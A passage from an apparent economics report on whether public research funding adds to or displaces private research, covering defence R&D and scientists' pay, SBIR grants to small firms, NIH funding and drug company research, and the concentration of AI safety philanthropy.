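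*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on these findings, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay rises. A general boom in engineering is therefore less likely to have caused the increase, since it should have raised pay in those fields too.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high because they ignore increases in scientists' pay. If a country spends 10 percent more on research and scientists' pay rises by 3 percent as a result, the amount of research rises by just under 7 percent. Counting the full 10 percent as additional research would overstate the increase by almost half.

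Higher pay also affects companies that receive no public money. A computer manufacturer without a federal contract still has to match the salaries that defence contractors offer electrical engineers. This makes its research more expensive, so the company may do less. Goolsbee describes this as direct crowding out.

### Why comparisons between companies miss the pay rise

Suppose two companies each employ 100 scientists at $100,000 a year from their own funds. One wins a defence contract, and competition for staff raises pay at both companies to $110,000. The contract makes related projects more attractive to the winner, which expands its self-funded team to 105. The other company can no longer afford some of its projects and cuts its team to 92.

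| | Own scientists | Own research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Each company before | 100 | $10.0 million |
| Winner after | 105 | $11.55 million |
| Other company after | 92 | $10.12 million |

Together, the two companies now employ 197 scientists from their own funds, three fewer than before the contract. A study that compares them would nevertheless suggest strong crowding in, because the winner employs 13 more scientists than the other company and spends $1.43 million more of its own money. The comparison is misleading because it uses the other company to estimate what would have happened without the contract, but the contract raised that company's costs too.

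This problem is common because most studies control for anything that affects all companies in the same year. Van Reenen (2022) points out in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* that these controls also remove the effect of a pay rise that affects everyone. He gives this warning even though he co-wrote the OECD study, which found crowding in.

The studies of defence research differ in how much a rise in scientists' pay could distort their results. The comparison of US states can't detect a national pay rise, or any research that companies across the country gave up because of it. *Does mission-oriented funding stimulate private R&D?*, an earlier version of the same study, argues that its figure is a lower bound for the national effect because some of the benefits of a state's research reach other states. That would be right if the only national effects were positive, but with a national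 pay rise, the figure could be too high or too low.

The OECD study compares countries, so its controls do not remove a pay rise that occurs in only one of them. Such a rise counts as extra private spending, which is why Moretti and colleagues looked at research employment and wages. In the 2019 draft, they concluded that the extra spending reflected more research staff, not only higher labour costs.

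They also found that the additional private research raised productivity, which would be surprising if all the money had gone into higher pay. Increasing defence research by 1 percent of an industry's value added raised the industry's yearly productivity growth from about 0.98 to 1.06 percent. However, the corresponding French estimates are too imprecise to confirm this, and the government-funded research may have raised productivity directly.

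Pallante and colleagues also found that when a state's defence research spending rose by 1 percent, the number of engineers there rose by 0.05 to 0.07 percent, about half the percentage increase in private research spending. They found no clear increase in the number of computer specialists or life scientists. If engineers were representative of research staff, roughly half of the extra private spending would have gone to hiring more people and the rest to higher pay, equipment and other costs.

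But the figure includes engineers whom the defence department was paying, and many engineers do no research. Some may also have moved to California from other states, which would not increase the number of engineers in the country. The employment results make it unlikely that defence spending only raised pay, but they do not show how many more people entered research nationally.

### How much of $164 is extra research

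Combining the aerospace and pay estimates gives a rough range for the increase in research. If the government spends another $100 on aerospace research and companies add $64, total spending rises by $164. If that figure overstates the increase in research by 30 percent, the true increase is about $126 at the old pay rates ($164 / 1.3), and if it overstates it by 50 percent, about $109 ($164 / 1.5).

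| Assumption about pay | Extra research | Higher pay | Extra research beyond the government's $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay does not change | $164 | $0 | $64 |
| Estimate is 30% too high | $126 | $38 | $26 |
| Estimate is 50% too high | $109 | $55 | $9 |

On these assumptions, the government's $100 still leads to slightly more than $100 of additional research, but most of the apparent crowding in disappears. If higher pay instead absorbed 30 to 50 percent of total spending, a stronger claim than Goolsbee's, only $82 to $115 would be left, and the country could end up with less new research than the government paid for.

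The two studies can be combined only roughly, because Goolsbee's correction comes from American pay data and applies to research policy in general, while the elasticity is an average over 26 countries and many industries. Aeronautical engineers were among those whose pay rose most, so the correction for aerospace could be larger than 50 percent, but Moretti and colleagues' evidence on employment suggests that it could be smaller in their data. Their estimate may also already exclude part of the pay rise, if salaries rose in several countries at once. A response of +0.64 in dollars could therefore mean a much smaller response in research, but the exact figures in the table deserve little weight.

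Higher pay is a cost to the funder, but for society it is partly a transfer to scientists. It may also attract more people into research over time.

### How the supply of researchers adjusts

How much research the money buys depends on how many more people work in research when pay rises. If a 1 percent rise in pay brings in 2 percent more researchers, total pay rises by about 3 percent, and two thirds of that increase pays for more research. The next table applies the same reasoning to the $164, assuming that all research spending is pay.

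| Increase in researchers when pay rises 1% | Share of extra spending that is extra research | Out of $164 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| 0.5% | 1/3 | $55 |
| 1% | 1/2 | $82 |
| 2% | 2/3 | $109 |
| 4% | 4/5 | $131 |

The first row is the extreme case David and Hall modelled, in which the number of researchers is fixed. Goolsbee's 50 percent correction matches the row for 2 percent. Spending on equipment and buildings would increase the share that buys research, as long as their prices did not also rise.

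In the first year or two, new researchers have to come mostly from other jobs, other fields or other countries. Immigration can help quickly. Van Reenen reports that the number of American J-1 visas, which go to exchange visitors, including many researchers, rose from around 150,000 in 1991 to over 330,000 in 2015.

Defence work benefits less directly from immigration, because military laboratories and contractors often hire only US citizens for critical research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) note in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that this makes these employers particularly sensitive to the number of American scientists. When a citizen leaves a civilian job for a defence contractor, an immigrant engineer can still fill it, but only if the civilian employer can hire from abroad. These limits on hiring may be one reason defence spending raised the pay of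 physicists and aeronautical engineers so much.

The number of researchers can grow substantially over longer periods. In Van Reenen's figures, researchers made up about 0.5 percent of American workers in 1981 and 0.9 percent in 2017. In South Korea, their share rose from 0.6 percent in 2001 to 1.5 percent in 2018. It is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from higher pay, since countries also expanded their universities and companies needed more technical staff.

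Finland offers better evidence that training capacity matters. It expanded technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s, and people who grew up near one were more likely to become engineers. According to research that Van Reenen cites, establishing three of these universities led Finnish inventors to obtain about 20 percent more US patents.

The doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 shows how funding growth can end before new scientists finish training. Supporters in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The Bush administration then kept the budget roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. A student who began a six-year doctorate in 2000 would have finished in 2006, three years after the growth stopped. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the rapid rise and the slowdown caused substantial adjustment problems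 for researchers. The money also did little to fix the long-standing career problems that discourage young people from entering science.

Established researchers responded faster than students could, submitting more proposals and doing more research when NIH offered more and larger grants. But researchers also submit more proposals when an agency cuts the number of awards, because each proposal is less likely to succeed. A rise in applications can therefore mean either that more research capacity is available or that existing researchers are struggling to find money.

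Blume-Kohout and colleagues found that each extra federal dollar brought universities 33 cents of other funding in the same years, but they too measured dollars rather than the amount of research done. If the NIH doubling raised the cost of biomedical researchers, some of those 33 cents paid for higher salaries, and the federal dollar bought less research than before.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that governments set a long-run target for research as a share of GDP and raise funding smoothly until they reach it. They also suggest temporary "bridge funding" for researchers when budgets fall suddenly, and a preference for younger applicants when proposals are equally good, because younger researchers have more years to use what they learn. Van Reenen argues for directly funding more doctoral and postdoctoral training. Training increases the supply of scientists and makes research cheaper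 for every other funder, whereas research grants increase demand for scientists and push up their pay. The main drawback of training is the delay, so a funder that needs results within two years has to hire existing researchers.

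## Government research grants to small firms

It is hard to tell from industry and state totals whether a particular grant changed what a company did. Some of the best evidence on that comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which 11 US agencies fund research at companies with fewer than 500 employees. Scott Wallsten and Sabrina Howell studied different stages of the programme, different kinds of firms and different outcomes, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Wallsten found that firms cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar they received. Howell found that a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a share of them.

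A firm first applies for a Phase 1 award, which pays for several months of work to test whether an idea is feasible. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 award, usually several times larger, to develop the idea. The government takes no shares in the firm and generally doesn't require it to add its own money, so the grant's terms can't cause crowding in, though they may at universities.

### A dollar lost for each dollar granted

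*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten 2000) studied 513 firms and the Phase 2 awards made between 1990 and 1992. Firms that already do a lot of research win more grants, which biases a simple comparison in the grants' favour. To correct for this, Wallsten used the total SBIR budget of the agencies that could fund each firm as an instrument. An agency must spend its whole SBIR budget, so a firm whose field matches a well-funded agency has a better chance of winning than an equally good firm in another field.

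With this correction, each award of about $500,000 lowered a firm's own research spending by about $530,000, or $1.06 for each dollar awarded, which is full crowding out. The awards had no effect on employment, although a simple comparison had suggested that they increased it.

The research spending result covers far fewer firms than the employment result because, as Wallsten explains in *The R&D Boondoggle*, only publicly traded companies have to disclose their research spending. That left 81 observations. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2.0 to −0.2, which is evidence of some crowding out but can't establish that it was complete. Publicly traded companies are also probably among the small firms that need a grant least.

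Wallsten's instrument may also be flawed, because military budgets were shrinking as the Cold War ended and the Defense Department is the largest SBIR funder. If companies in defence-related fields cut their research because they expected fewer orders, those cuts could appear in Wallsten's estimates as an effect of the grants.

### Projects that would have gone ahead anyway

Wallsten attributes the crowding out to officials choosing the wrong projects. Under SBIR guidelines, they were supposed to select proposals for technical merit and commercial potential, criteria a private investor might also use. Stiglitz and Wallsten (1999), in *Public-Private Technology Partnerships*, point out that a grant to a project the firm would have paid for anyway is just a transfer to the firm.

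Suppose three firms each ask for $500,000 to cover the full cost of a project.

| Project | Value to the firm | Value to others | Without a grant | Response if funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor with buyers waiting | $800,000 | $200,000 | Goes ahead | −1 |
| Test method that rivals can copy | $400,000 | $600,000 | Does not happen | 0 |
| Device with few uses | $300,000 | $0 | Does not happen | 0 |

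The test method is the best use of public money, because it creates $1 million of value for $500,000 and no firm would pay for it alone. Funding the device would waste $200,000. But an official looking for commercial potential would fund the sensor, and the grant would only replace money the firm would have spent anyway.

Officials had reasons to choose projects like the sensor. Congress's auditors evaluated SBIR by asking winners whether their projects had succeeded in the market, and in 1992 they criticised the Defense Department because few of its projects had. An official who funded risky projects that no company would fund would have looked worse on this measure.

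Wallsten proposed a better test, which was to follow proposals that scored almost as well as the winners but received no grant. If these proposals attracted private funding, the winning ones probably could have too.

### Energy firms just above and below the line

Howell (2017) made this kind of comparison in *Financing Innovation*, using firms that applied for grants from the US Department of Energy. Each competition covered a topic such as solar-powered desalination. Officials ranked the firms without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the number of awards. A typical competition had about ten applicants and one or two winners, so whether the second-ranked firm won depended largely on a decision unrelated to its quality. Comparing firms on either side of the award cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design.

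The results below come from an earlier draft, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), and cover competitions from 1995 onwards. Phase 1 awards were worth up to $150,000 and Phase 2 awards up to $1 million.

| Outcome | Without Phase 1 | With Phase 1 | Added effect of Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later raised venture capital | 10% | 19% | None visible |
| Ever sold a product or service | 52% | 63% | None visible |
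| Patents within three years | Baseline | 2.7 times as many | Much weaker |

The venture capital result is the most reliable of the three. It barely changes when more or fewer firms on each side of the award cutoff are included, and more than two thirds of the effect appears within two years. The revenue data don't include the date of a firm's first sale, so some sales may have come before the award. Without adjustments for the firms' other characteristics, the patent effect falls to a factor of about 1.6 and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

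These results suggest that, without the grants, investors would not have backed most of the projects that the energy officials funded. About nine in ten of the firms just below the line never raised venture capital, and the officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would raise it. But some of the losing firms may have continued their projects with their own money, and Howell could not have detected this from the data.

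Howell recorded whether a firm raised venture capital but not how much, which investors often keep private, so the results can't be converted directly into a response per dollar. One winner, the wave-energy company Oscilla Power, raised $1.6 million six months after its Phase 1 award. If every additional deal were that size, an increase of 9 percentage points in the chance of a deal would bring in an average of $144,000 for each $150,000 grant, a response of +0.96. With deals of $5 million, the response would be +3.

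Even that would overstate the gain to the energy field if investors switched from one start-up to another. Howell checked for this by comparing competitions whose winners and losers came from the same metropolitan area, and so were more likely to be approaching the same investors, with the other competitions. The grant raised the chance of receiving venture capital by 11.9 percentage points in the first group and 9.9 points in the second, a difference that is not statistically significant. The winners therefore don't seem to have taken much money from the losers, but Howell could not test whether they took it from firms that never applied.

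### Why the larger grants did less

Wallsten studied only Phase 2 awards, and Howell also found little benefit from Phase 2. Her estimates of its effect on venture capital are close to zero or slightly negative. They are imprecise, but even the top of the margin of error, an increase of 12 percentage points, would make Phase 2 only about a fifth as effective per dollar as Phase 1. Much of the apparent conflict thus comes from comparing Wallsten's Phase 2 result with Howell's Phase 1 result.

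One reason for the weak effect is that many of the most promising firms had already left the programme. About 37 percent of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2. Of these, 19 percent raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with only 8 or 9 percent of those that did apply, whether they won or lost. Founders told Howell that the paperwork was often not worth the trouble once they had private money.

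Phase 1 also pays for evidence that the technology works, which investors particularly want. Oscilla's chief executive said that the engineering and prototype tests funded by its grant helped the company raise money. Howell favours this explanation over the idea that the award itself signals quality, because the rankings used to choose winners don't predict success, so investors should learn very little from an award. Once a firm has a working prototype, another million dollars may do less to change an investor's mind.

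In 2012 the Energy Department spent $111.9 million on 111 Phase 2 awards and $38.3 million on 257 Phase 1 awards. Howell calculates that moving all the Phase 2 money to Phase 1 would have funded another 750 firms. But some investors may back Phase 1 winners partly because they expect a larger grant to follow, so ending Phase 2 could make Phase 1 less effective.

### Firms that are short of cash

A company with plenty of cash can already pay for every project it expects to be profitable, so a grant may not change its plans. A grant should do more for a start-up that can't borrow against an untested idea, and Howell's results mostly fit this prediction.

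| Type of firm | Increase in chance of venture capital |
|---|---|
| Under 10 years old | 13.6 percentage points |
| 10 years or older | 4.7 percentage points |
| Newer technologies, such as solar and wind | 18.1 percentage points |
| Established technologies, such as coal and gas | 7.2 percentage points |

The grants also helped more when investors across the country were making fewer deals. The effect was larger in cities with more venture capital, which fits less well because firms there should find it easier to raise money. Perhaps a working prototype is less useful without investors nearby to show it to. Josh Lerner found something similar, according to slides published by the National Academies. Firms that won SBIR awards between 1983 and 1985 grew faster than comparable firms, but only if they were in regions with a lot of venture capital and had no earlier awards.

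Firms that win repeatedly seem to benefit less in the energy programme too. In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), Howell estimates that the effect on patents, weighted by how often other patents cite them, shrinks by 20 percent with each previous award. Wallsten's sample included many repeat winners, and 61 of its 513 firms received more than ten awards each in three years. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research published by NBER, Howell writes that SBIR awards seem to crowd out private investment at larger firms that win many of them. Her results support Wallsten's conclusion for the kind of company that probably dominated his evidence on research spending.

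Shortage of cash is not the whole explanation. Austrian research grants raised the chance that a firm would apply for a European patent by about 12 percentage points, with a stronger effect for older and more experienced firms, according to a 2024 study described by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*. The programme aimed to get firms to attempt harder projects than they otherwise would, which an established company may be better able to do.

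### Open and conventional competitions at the US Air Force

What the funder asks for can matter more than how much it pays. The Air Force traditionally used SBIR to request very specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares winners and losers near the cutoff for an award in both kinds of competition, using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before.

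| | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 award | About $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Length of project | 3 months | 9 months |
| Chance of venture capital | About +12 points | No effect |
| Chance of a military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | −8.6 points (not significant) |
| Chance of a patent | +8.9 points | Slight fall |
| Chance of more SBIR awards | No effect | Rise (weakly significant) |

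The open awards achieved more than the conventional ones with a third of the money. The conventional awards mainly led to more SBIR awards and had no positive effect on venture capital, patents or other military contracts, including before 2018. The response of venture capital to them was therefore 0, whereas full crowding out would have reduced it dollar for dollar.

Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley, but this difference does not fully explain their success. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning an open award still increased military contracts and original patents, though the effect on venture capital was less certain. Conventional competitions with broader topics led to more patents than those with narrower ones. The Energy Department's topics are fairly broad, which may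 help explain why its Phase 1 grants worked while the Air Force's conventional ones did not.

Open winners could often adapt a civilian product they were already developing, then show investors that the military was interested too. Part of the effect therefore probably comes from the prospect of large military orders, which most other funders can't offer.

### A firm's own spending and its later success

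Wallsten measured what firms spent on research, while Howell measured how they fared afterwards. A grant can fail to raise research spending and still help the firm. For example, a firm that planned to spend $500,000 of its own money on research might receive a $500,000 grant and use its own money to hire a sales team instead. Its total research spending is unchanged, so the response is −1, but the sales team may help it earn revenue and attract investors.

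Howell could not observe how firms used their grants, but the 2019 report gives some indication. Winning a Phase 1 grant raised a firm's employment by about 19 percent and its revenue by 15 percent, and average wages rose by 11 percent. Related research described in NBER's summary found that firms used part of the money to pay long-serving employees, who had apparently accepted low pay at first in return for more later. Such payments help a young firm keep its staff but don't necessarily fund more research.

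Measured research spending can also rise when firms are doing little more research. What Works Growth's *Evidence Review* (2015) notes that small firms may start keeping more formal records when they apply for a grant, and may relabel existing work as research. A study that measured only spending would then show crowding-in that had not happened.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

Evidence from Europe supports the more favourable results. The European Union modelled a grant scheme for small firms on SBIR, and *The causal effects of R&D grants*, a presentation of research by Santoleri and co-authors, reports that the scheme increased firms' investment, innovation and chances of later raising private equity. This study also compared firms just above and just below the cutoff for an award. The increase in investment makes it less likely that firms simply replaced their own money with the grants.

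Reviews covering more countries and types of grant have not settled the matter. David and Hall tried to explain a conflicting literature of more than 50 papers. Two decades later, Moretti and colleagues still described the results as mixed, citing a 2016 meta-analysis by Dimos and Pugh. Santoleri et al. cite the same meta-analysis and conclude that there is no definitive answer, although studies tend to report positive effects. That tendency is weak evidence by itself, because researchers and journals may be less interested in studies that find no effect.

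What Works Growth found that research grants were more likely to help small and medium-sized firms than large ones. It adds that public money is a small part of a large company's research budget, so any benefit is harder to detect.

A single average would be of limited use even if economists agreed on one. If the response were −1 at established companies that win many grants and +0.5 at new firms with little cash, the average across equal numbers of each would be −0.25, which is wrong for both. A response of 0 or somewhat above is a more reasonable assumption than Wallsten's −1 for a new firm testing its first prototype. If a company has won dozens of grants and can raise money elsewhere, another grant probably replaces much of what it would have spent itself.

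## Public biomedical science and drug company research

Unlike SBIR grants, which go to firms, government funding for biomedical science goes mostly to universities, and drug companies then decide how much of their own research to do. The estimates of company spending all show crowding in, but they range from less than $1 to more than $8 of company research per public dollar. The study that best isolates the causal effect of public funding measures patents rather than spending, and its results are consistent with a response near the bottom of that range.

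### How outside science changes a company's return

Research done outside a company can make the company's own research more profitable by showing it where to look. In 1979 NIH began funding the immunologist James Allison to study how T cells, a type of immune cell, switch on and off. His laboratory discovered that a protein, CTLA-4, acts as a brake on the immune system, and that tumours exploit it. Nobody could patent that fact (USC Schaeffer Center, *What the Left and Right Both Get Wrong About the NIH*), but it helped launch a class of drugs that now treat more than 20 types of cancer.

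Public research also produces tools and trained staff. For years nobody could grow the hepatitis C virus in a laboratory, until publicly funded virologists engineered a version that multiplies in cultured cells. Companies across the industry then used it to test drugs. NIH training grants help train young scientists whom companies may later hire.

Suppose a drug would cost $200 million to develop and bring in $1.5 billion if it worked. With a 10 percent chance of success, expected sales are $150 million, so the company does not develop it. A university then spends $20 million of public money identifying a better target in the body, which raises the chance to 20 percent and expected sales to $300 million. The company now spends the $200 million, which is $10 for each public dollar, or a response of +10.

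Public research can also reduce company spending. If the company had already planned to spend $20 million finding the target itself, the public money only replaces that spending, a response of −1. If the published findings also help a rival that will take half the sales, expected sales fall back to $150 million and the company may cancel the project. Responses far above +1 are possible in this industry because developing a drug costs much more than the discovery behind it. The average response should be much smaller, since few grants determine whether a drug project goes ahead.

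### Separate estimates for basic and clinical research

*Does Public Scientific Research Complement Private Investment in Research and Development* (Toole 2007) examines drug companies' research spending in seven medical areas over 18 years. It relates company spending in each year to NIH spending in earlier years and adds up the effects. It separates basic research, which studies how bodies and diseases work, from clinical research, which involves patients.

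| NIH spending on | Elasticity of company research | Response per dollar | Time to build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 1.69 | +8.38 | 8 years |
| Clinical research | 0.40 | +2.35 | 3 years |

The dollar figures come from an earlier version, Toole (2005), *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Industry R&D Investment?* Toole attributes the differences to how relevant each kind of research is to companies and to how much scientific and commercial uncertainty remains. A clinical result is closer to a product, so companies can act on it sooner.

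Companies respond to basic research in two waves, one in the first two years and another in years seven and eight, according to *Medical Research*, a British report on the returns to such research. Perhaps they look into a new finding immediately, then wait for academics to reduce the uncertainty before paying for expensive trials.

The +8.38 figure is probably much too high. Toole had no instrument to rule out a common cause, such as a scientific breakthrough that made both NIH and companies spend more on the same diseases. The elasticity also implausibly implies that doubling public basic research would eventually more than triple company research.

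### British estimates

OHE's *Forward Together* (2009) used two American studies to estimate that an extra £1 of public medical research in Britain would bring £2.20 to £5.10 of company research. *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research* (Sussex, Feng and colleagues, 2016) replaced this with an estimate from British data for 1982 to 2012, and found that an extra £1 came with £0.83 to £1.07 of company research in the UK. Its measure of public research includes charities as well as government, so it comes closer than Toole's to covering philanthropic funders.

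Sussex and colleagues' data are weak, however. No source breaks down British companies' research spending by disease, so they divided the total according to each disease's share of scientific papers with industry authors. They split much of the government spending in a similar way and extrapolated many of the early figures.

The timing also gives reason for doubt. About 44 percent of the extra company spending appears within a year, but a new medical research grant typically takes about three years to produce its first paper. Companies may have been responding to new staff, early news of results or the prospect of joint projects, or something else may have raised both kinds of spending at once. Sussex and colleagues controlled for worldwide drug sales in each disease area, which rules out one obvious common cause.

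### Chance differences in NIH funding

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) dealt with the problem of common causes by finding research areas that got more or less NIH money by chance. It defined an area as one disease studied with one set of methods in one year, such as cancer research on cell signalling in 1995.

NIH's rules create the chance differences in funding. About 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, score the applications and rank them against others on the same topic. Each NIH institute must then fund its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Two equally good cancer applications can therefore get different funding decisions if one faced stronger competition in its committee.

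Azoulay and colleagues give a simplified example. Ten cancer applications, each for $2 million, fall close to the cancer institute's cutoff. Five are on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology. If chance alone decided which were funded, the expected funding for each topic would be $5 million. The institute funds two of the cell signalling projects and three of the tumour physiology ones. Cell signalling therefore receives $4 million, $1 million less than expected, and tumour physiology receives a $1 million windfall.

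The study used these windfalls as an instrument, counting the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff and adjusting for their scores and ranks. Areas with a windfall one year did not have more funding in the years before and after, which they should have had if the windfalls had gone to fashionable fields.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.3. A comparison that did not use the windfalls gave a similar but more precise estimate of 3.6.

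More than half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one NIH was funding research on, so a study that matches public and company research by disease can miss much of the effect.

### Whether companies replaced or moved their own research

If NIH only paid for work that companies would otherwise have done, more patents would cite NIH-funded papers but the total number of patents would stay the same. Azoulay and colleagues therefore counted all private patents that cited research on similar topics, whoever funded it. The figure of 2.7 is the increase in this total. Patents that directly cited NIH-funded papers increased by 2.3, so there is no sign that these patents displaced others in the same area.

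Companies might still have moved scientists into the funded areas from elsewhere. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues looked at companies that patented in a funded area and counted their patents from the same year for other diseases using other methods. If companies had moved their effort, the number of these patents should have fallen. The total did not fall, and the average per company barely changed.

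This second test is weaker because it does not use the windfalls and leaves out any company that stopped patenting in the funded area. Neither test measures spending. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that companies could obtain more patents while spending less if public science helped them choose better projects or supplied them with better-trained staff.

### From patents to dollars

The patent results can be roughly converted into company spending. In the estimate based on windfalls, 1 percent more NIH funding brings 0.44 percent more patents. Drug and biotechnology companies paid for 52 percent of American medical research in 2008 and NIH for 28 percent, so companies spent about $1.86 for each NIH dollar. If their research spending rose in proportion to their patents, an untested assumption, each extra NIH dollar would bring about $0.80 more company spending (0.44 times $1.86). This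 is close to the British figure.

Sales of the resulting drugs also suggest that company research spending responds only modestly to public funding. Azoulay and colleagues estimate in one calculation that each NIH dollar leads to about $2.34 of drug sales over the drugs' lifetimes, and their other calculations give $1.39 to $2.78. No company would willingly spend an extra $8.38 on research to sell an extra $2.34 of drugs. Even the extra $2.35 that Toole estimates for clinical research would leave no profit.

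The sales figures are rough, and Azoulay and colleagues decline to calculate a rate of return from them. But unless the figures miss most of the sales, Toole's estimates must include a lot of research that companies would have done anyway. A response of around +1 is a more reasonable working figure. Some of that money may pay for higher salaries instead of more research, as in defence.

### Drugs linked to grants that a smaller NIH would have cut

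In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40 percent. Azoulay, two of the same colleagues and the economist Matt Clancy studied what such a cut might have done in the past. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used review scores to identify the lowest-rated 40 percent of the grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. They called these grants "at-risk" and looked for links between them and the patents on later drugs.

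Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts for 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023.

| Link between a drug's patents and NIH | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Patent acknowledges the grant directly | 40 drugs | 14 drugs |
| Patent cites a paper that the grant supported | 331 drugs | 286 drugs |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | | 65 drugs |

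The most widely reported result is that more than half of the drugs (286 of 557) have patents that cite at-risk research. This number depends heavily on how many papers drug patents cite. If 40 percent of NIH-funded papers come from at-risk grants and a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers at random, the chance that at least one is at-risk is 87 percent. Among drugs whose patents cite any NIH-funded paper, the actual share is 86 percent (286 of 331). The 65 drugs that pass the stricter test are more likely to have depended on at-risk research, although the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary.

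A citation also does not prove that a drug needed the cited research, as the researchers say in MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. The evidence is stronger for some individual drugs. In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines*, Brian Druker, who developed the leukaemia drug Gleevec, says the work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded discoveries, including the abnormal protein that Gleevec blocks. But only some of the research cited for Gleevec was at-risk research, so even his account does not establish that a 40 percent cut would have prevented the drug.

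The exercise can't measure how much private funding would have replaced NIH money, because the cut it examines never happened. It identifies what companies used, but not what they or anyone else would have paid for without NIH funding. Some of the researchers would have found other money, as others did after the real federal cuts that Babina and colleagues studied. Other laboratories might have made some of the same discoveries later.

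The count also omits a lot that a cut would have damaged. It covers only small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, and leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and medical devices. It also excludes discoveries that led to a drug through several further steps of research, and the scientists a cut would have kept from training.

Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally". The 2019 study measured the effects of small changes in funding, and its figure of 2.7 patents per $10 million may not hold for a 40 percent cut. Companies can adjust more easily to a slightly smaller supply of public science than to the loss of whole lines of research.

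Companies are unlikely to replace lost public research on a large scale because new drugs take so long to follow from it. Azoulay expects cuts to start affecting drugs about 15 years later. In the 2019 study, only about 20 percent of grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had led to a paper cited by a patent within ten years, though the share rose to nearly 40 percent for grants from the early 1990s. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 percent of grants had a link to an approved drug. A company that took over lost basic research would have to pay now for findings that might be useful in a decade or two, and that its competitors could also use.

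### Conditions for crowding in

Drug companies have unusually good reasons to build on public science, and companies in other industries, including AI, may not share them all. The most basic reason is that drug companies can sell what they develop. Sussex and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that the size of the potential market is a main driver of company research. In the example of the $200 million drug, suppose patients could pay so little that a successful drug would bring in only $300 million. Doubling the chance of success to 20 percent would then raise expected sales from $30 million to $60 million, and the company would still not start.

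Patents protect those sales. Anyone may use the discovery that a protein restrains the immune system, but only the patent holder may sell a particular drug that targets it. Azoulay and colleagues note that patents are the main way drug companies earn a return on their research. Without patents, a discovery that made a drug more likely to work would also make it easier for competitors to sell a copy, and companies might have little reason to pay for the trials.

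Companies also need staff who can understand and use outside findings. Cockburn and Henderson (1997), in *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, traced the histories of 21 important drugs and interviewed company managers and scientists. They found that companies had to do their own basic research to stay in close contact with academic science. A company does not have to be large to do this, since NIH funding increased patenting at firms with 500 or fewer employees by at least as large a percentage as at bigger firms.

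## Large donors and governments in AI safety funding

A few large funders pay for most AI safety research outside the frontier labs, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion to it in 2026. There are no good statistical estimates of how these funders respond to one another, so the main evidence comes from their own accounts of their decisions and from a few episodes. This evidence suggests that a new gift to a well-known group will often replace some of another funder's money, while a gift to a group that the largest funder avoids will mostly add to that group's total funding.

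### Who pays for research outside the labs

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grant recommendations mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026, it committed another $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

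The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, gives rough figures for most of the other large funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
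| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Three smaller funders | $6 million | $30 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1,780 million |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 74 percent of the 2025 total and 56 percent of the total expected for 2026. Funding is as concentrated as if it came from 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. These figures are 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, a measure of concentration that economists often use.

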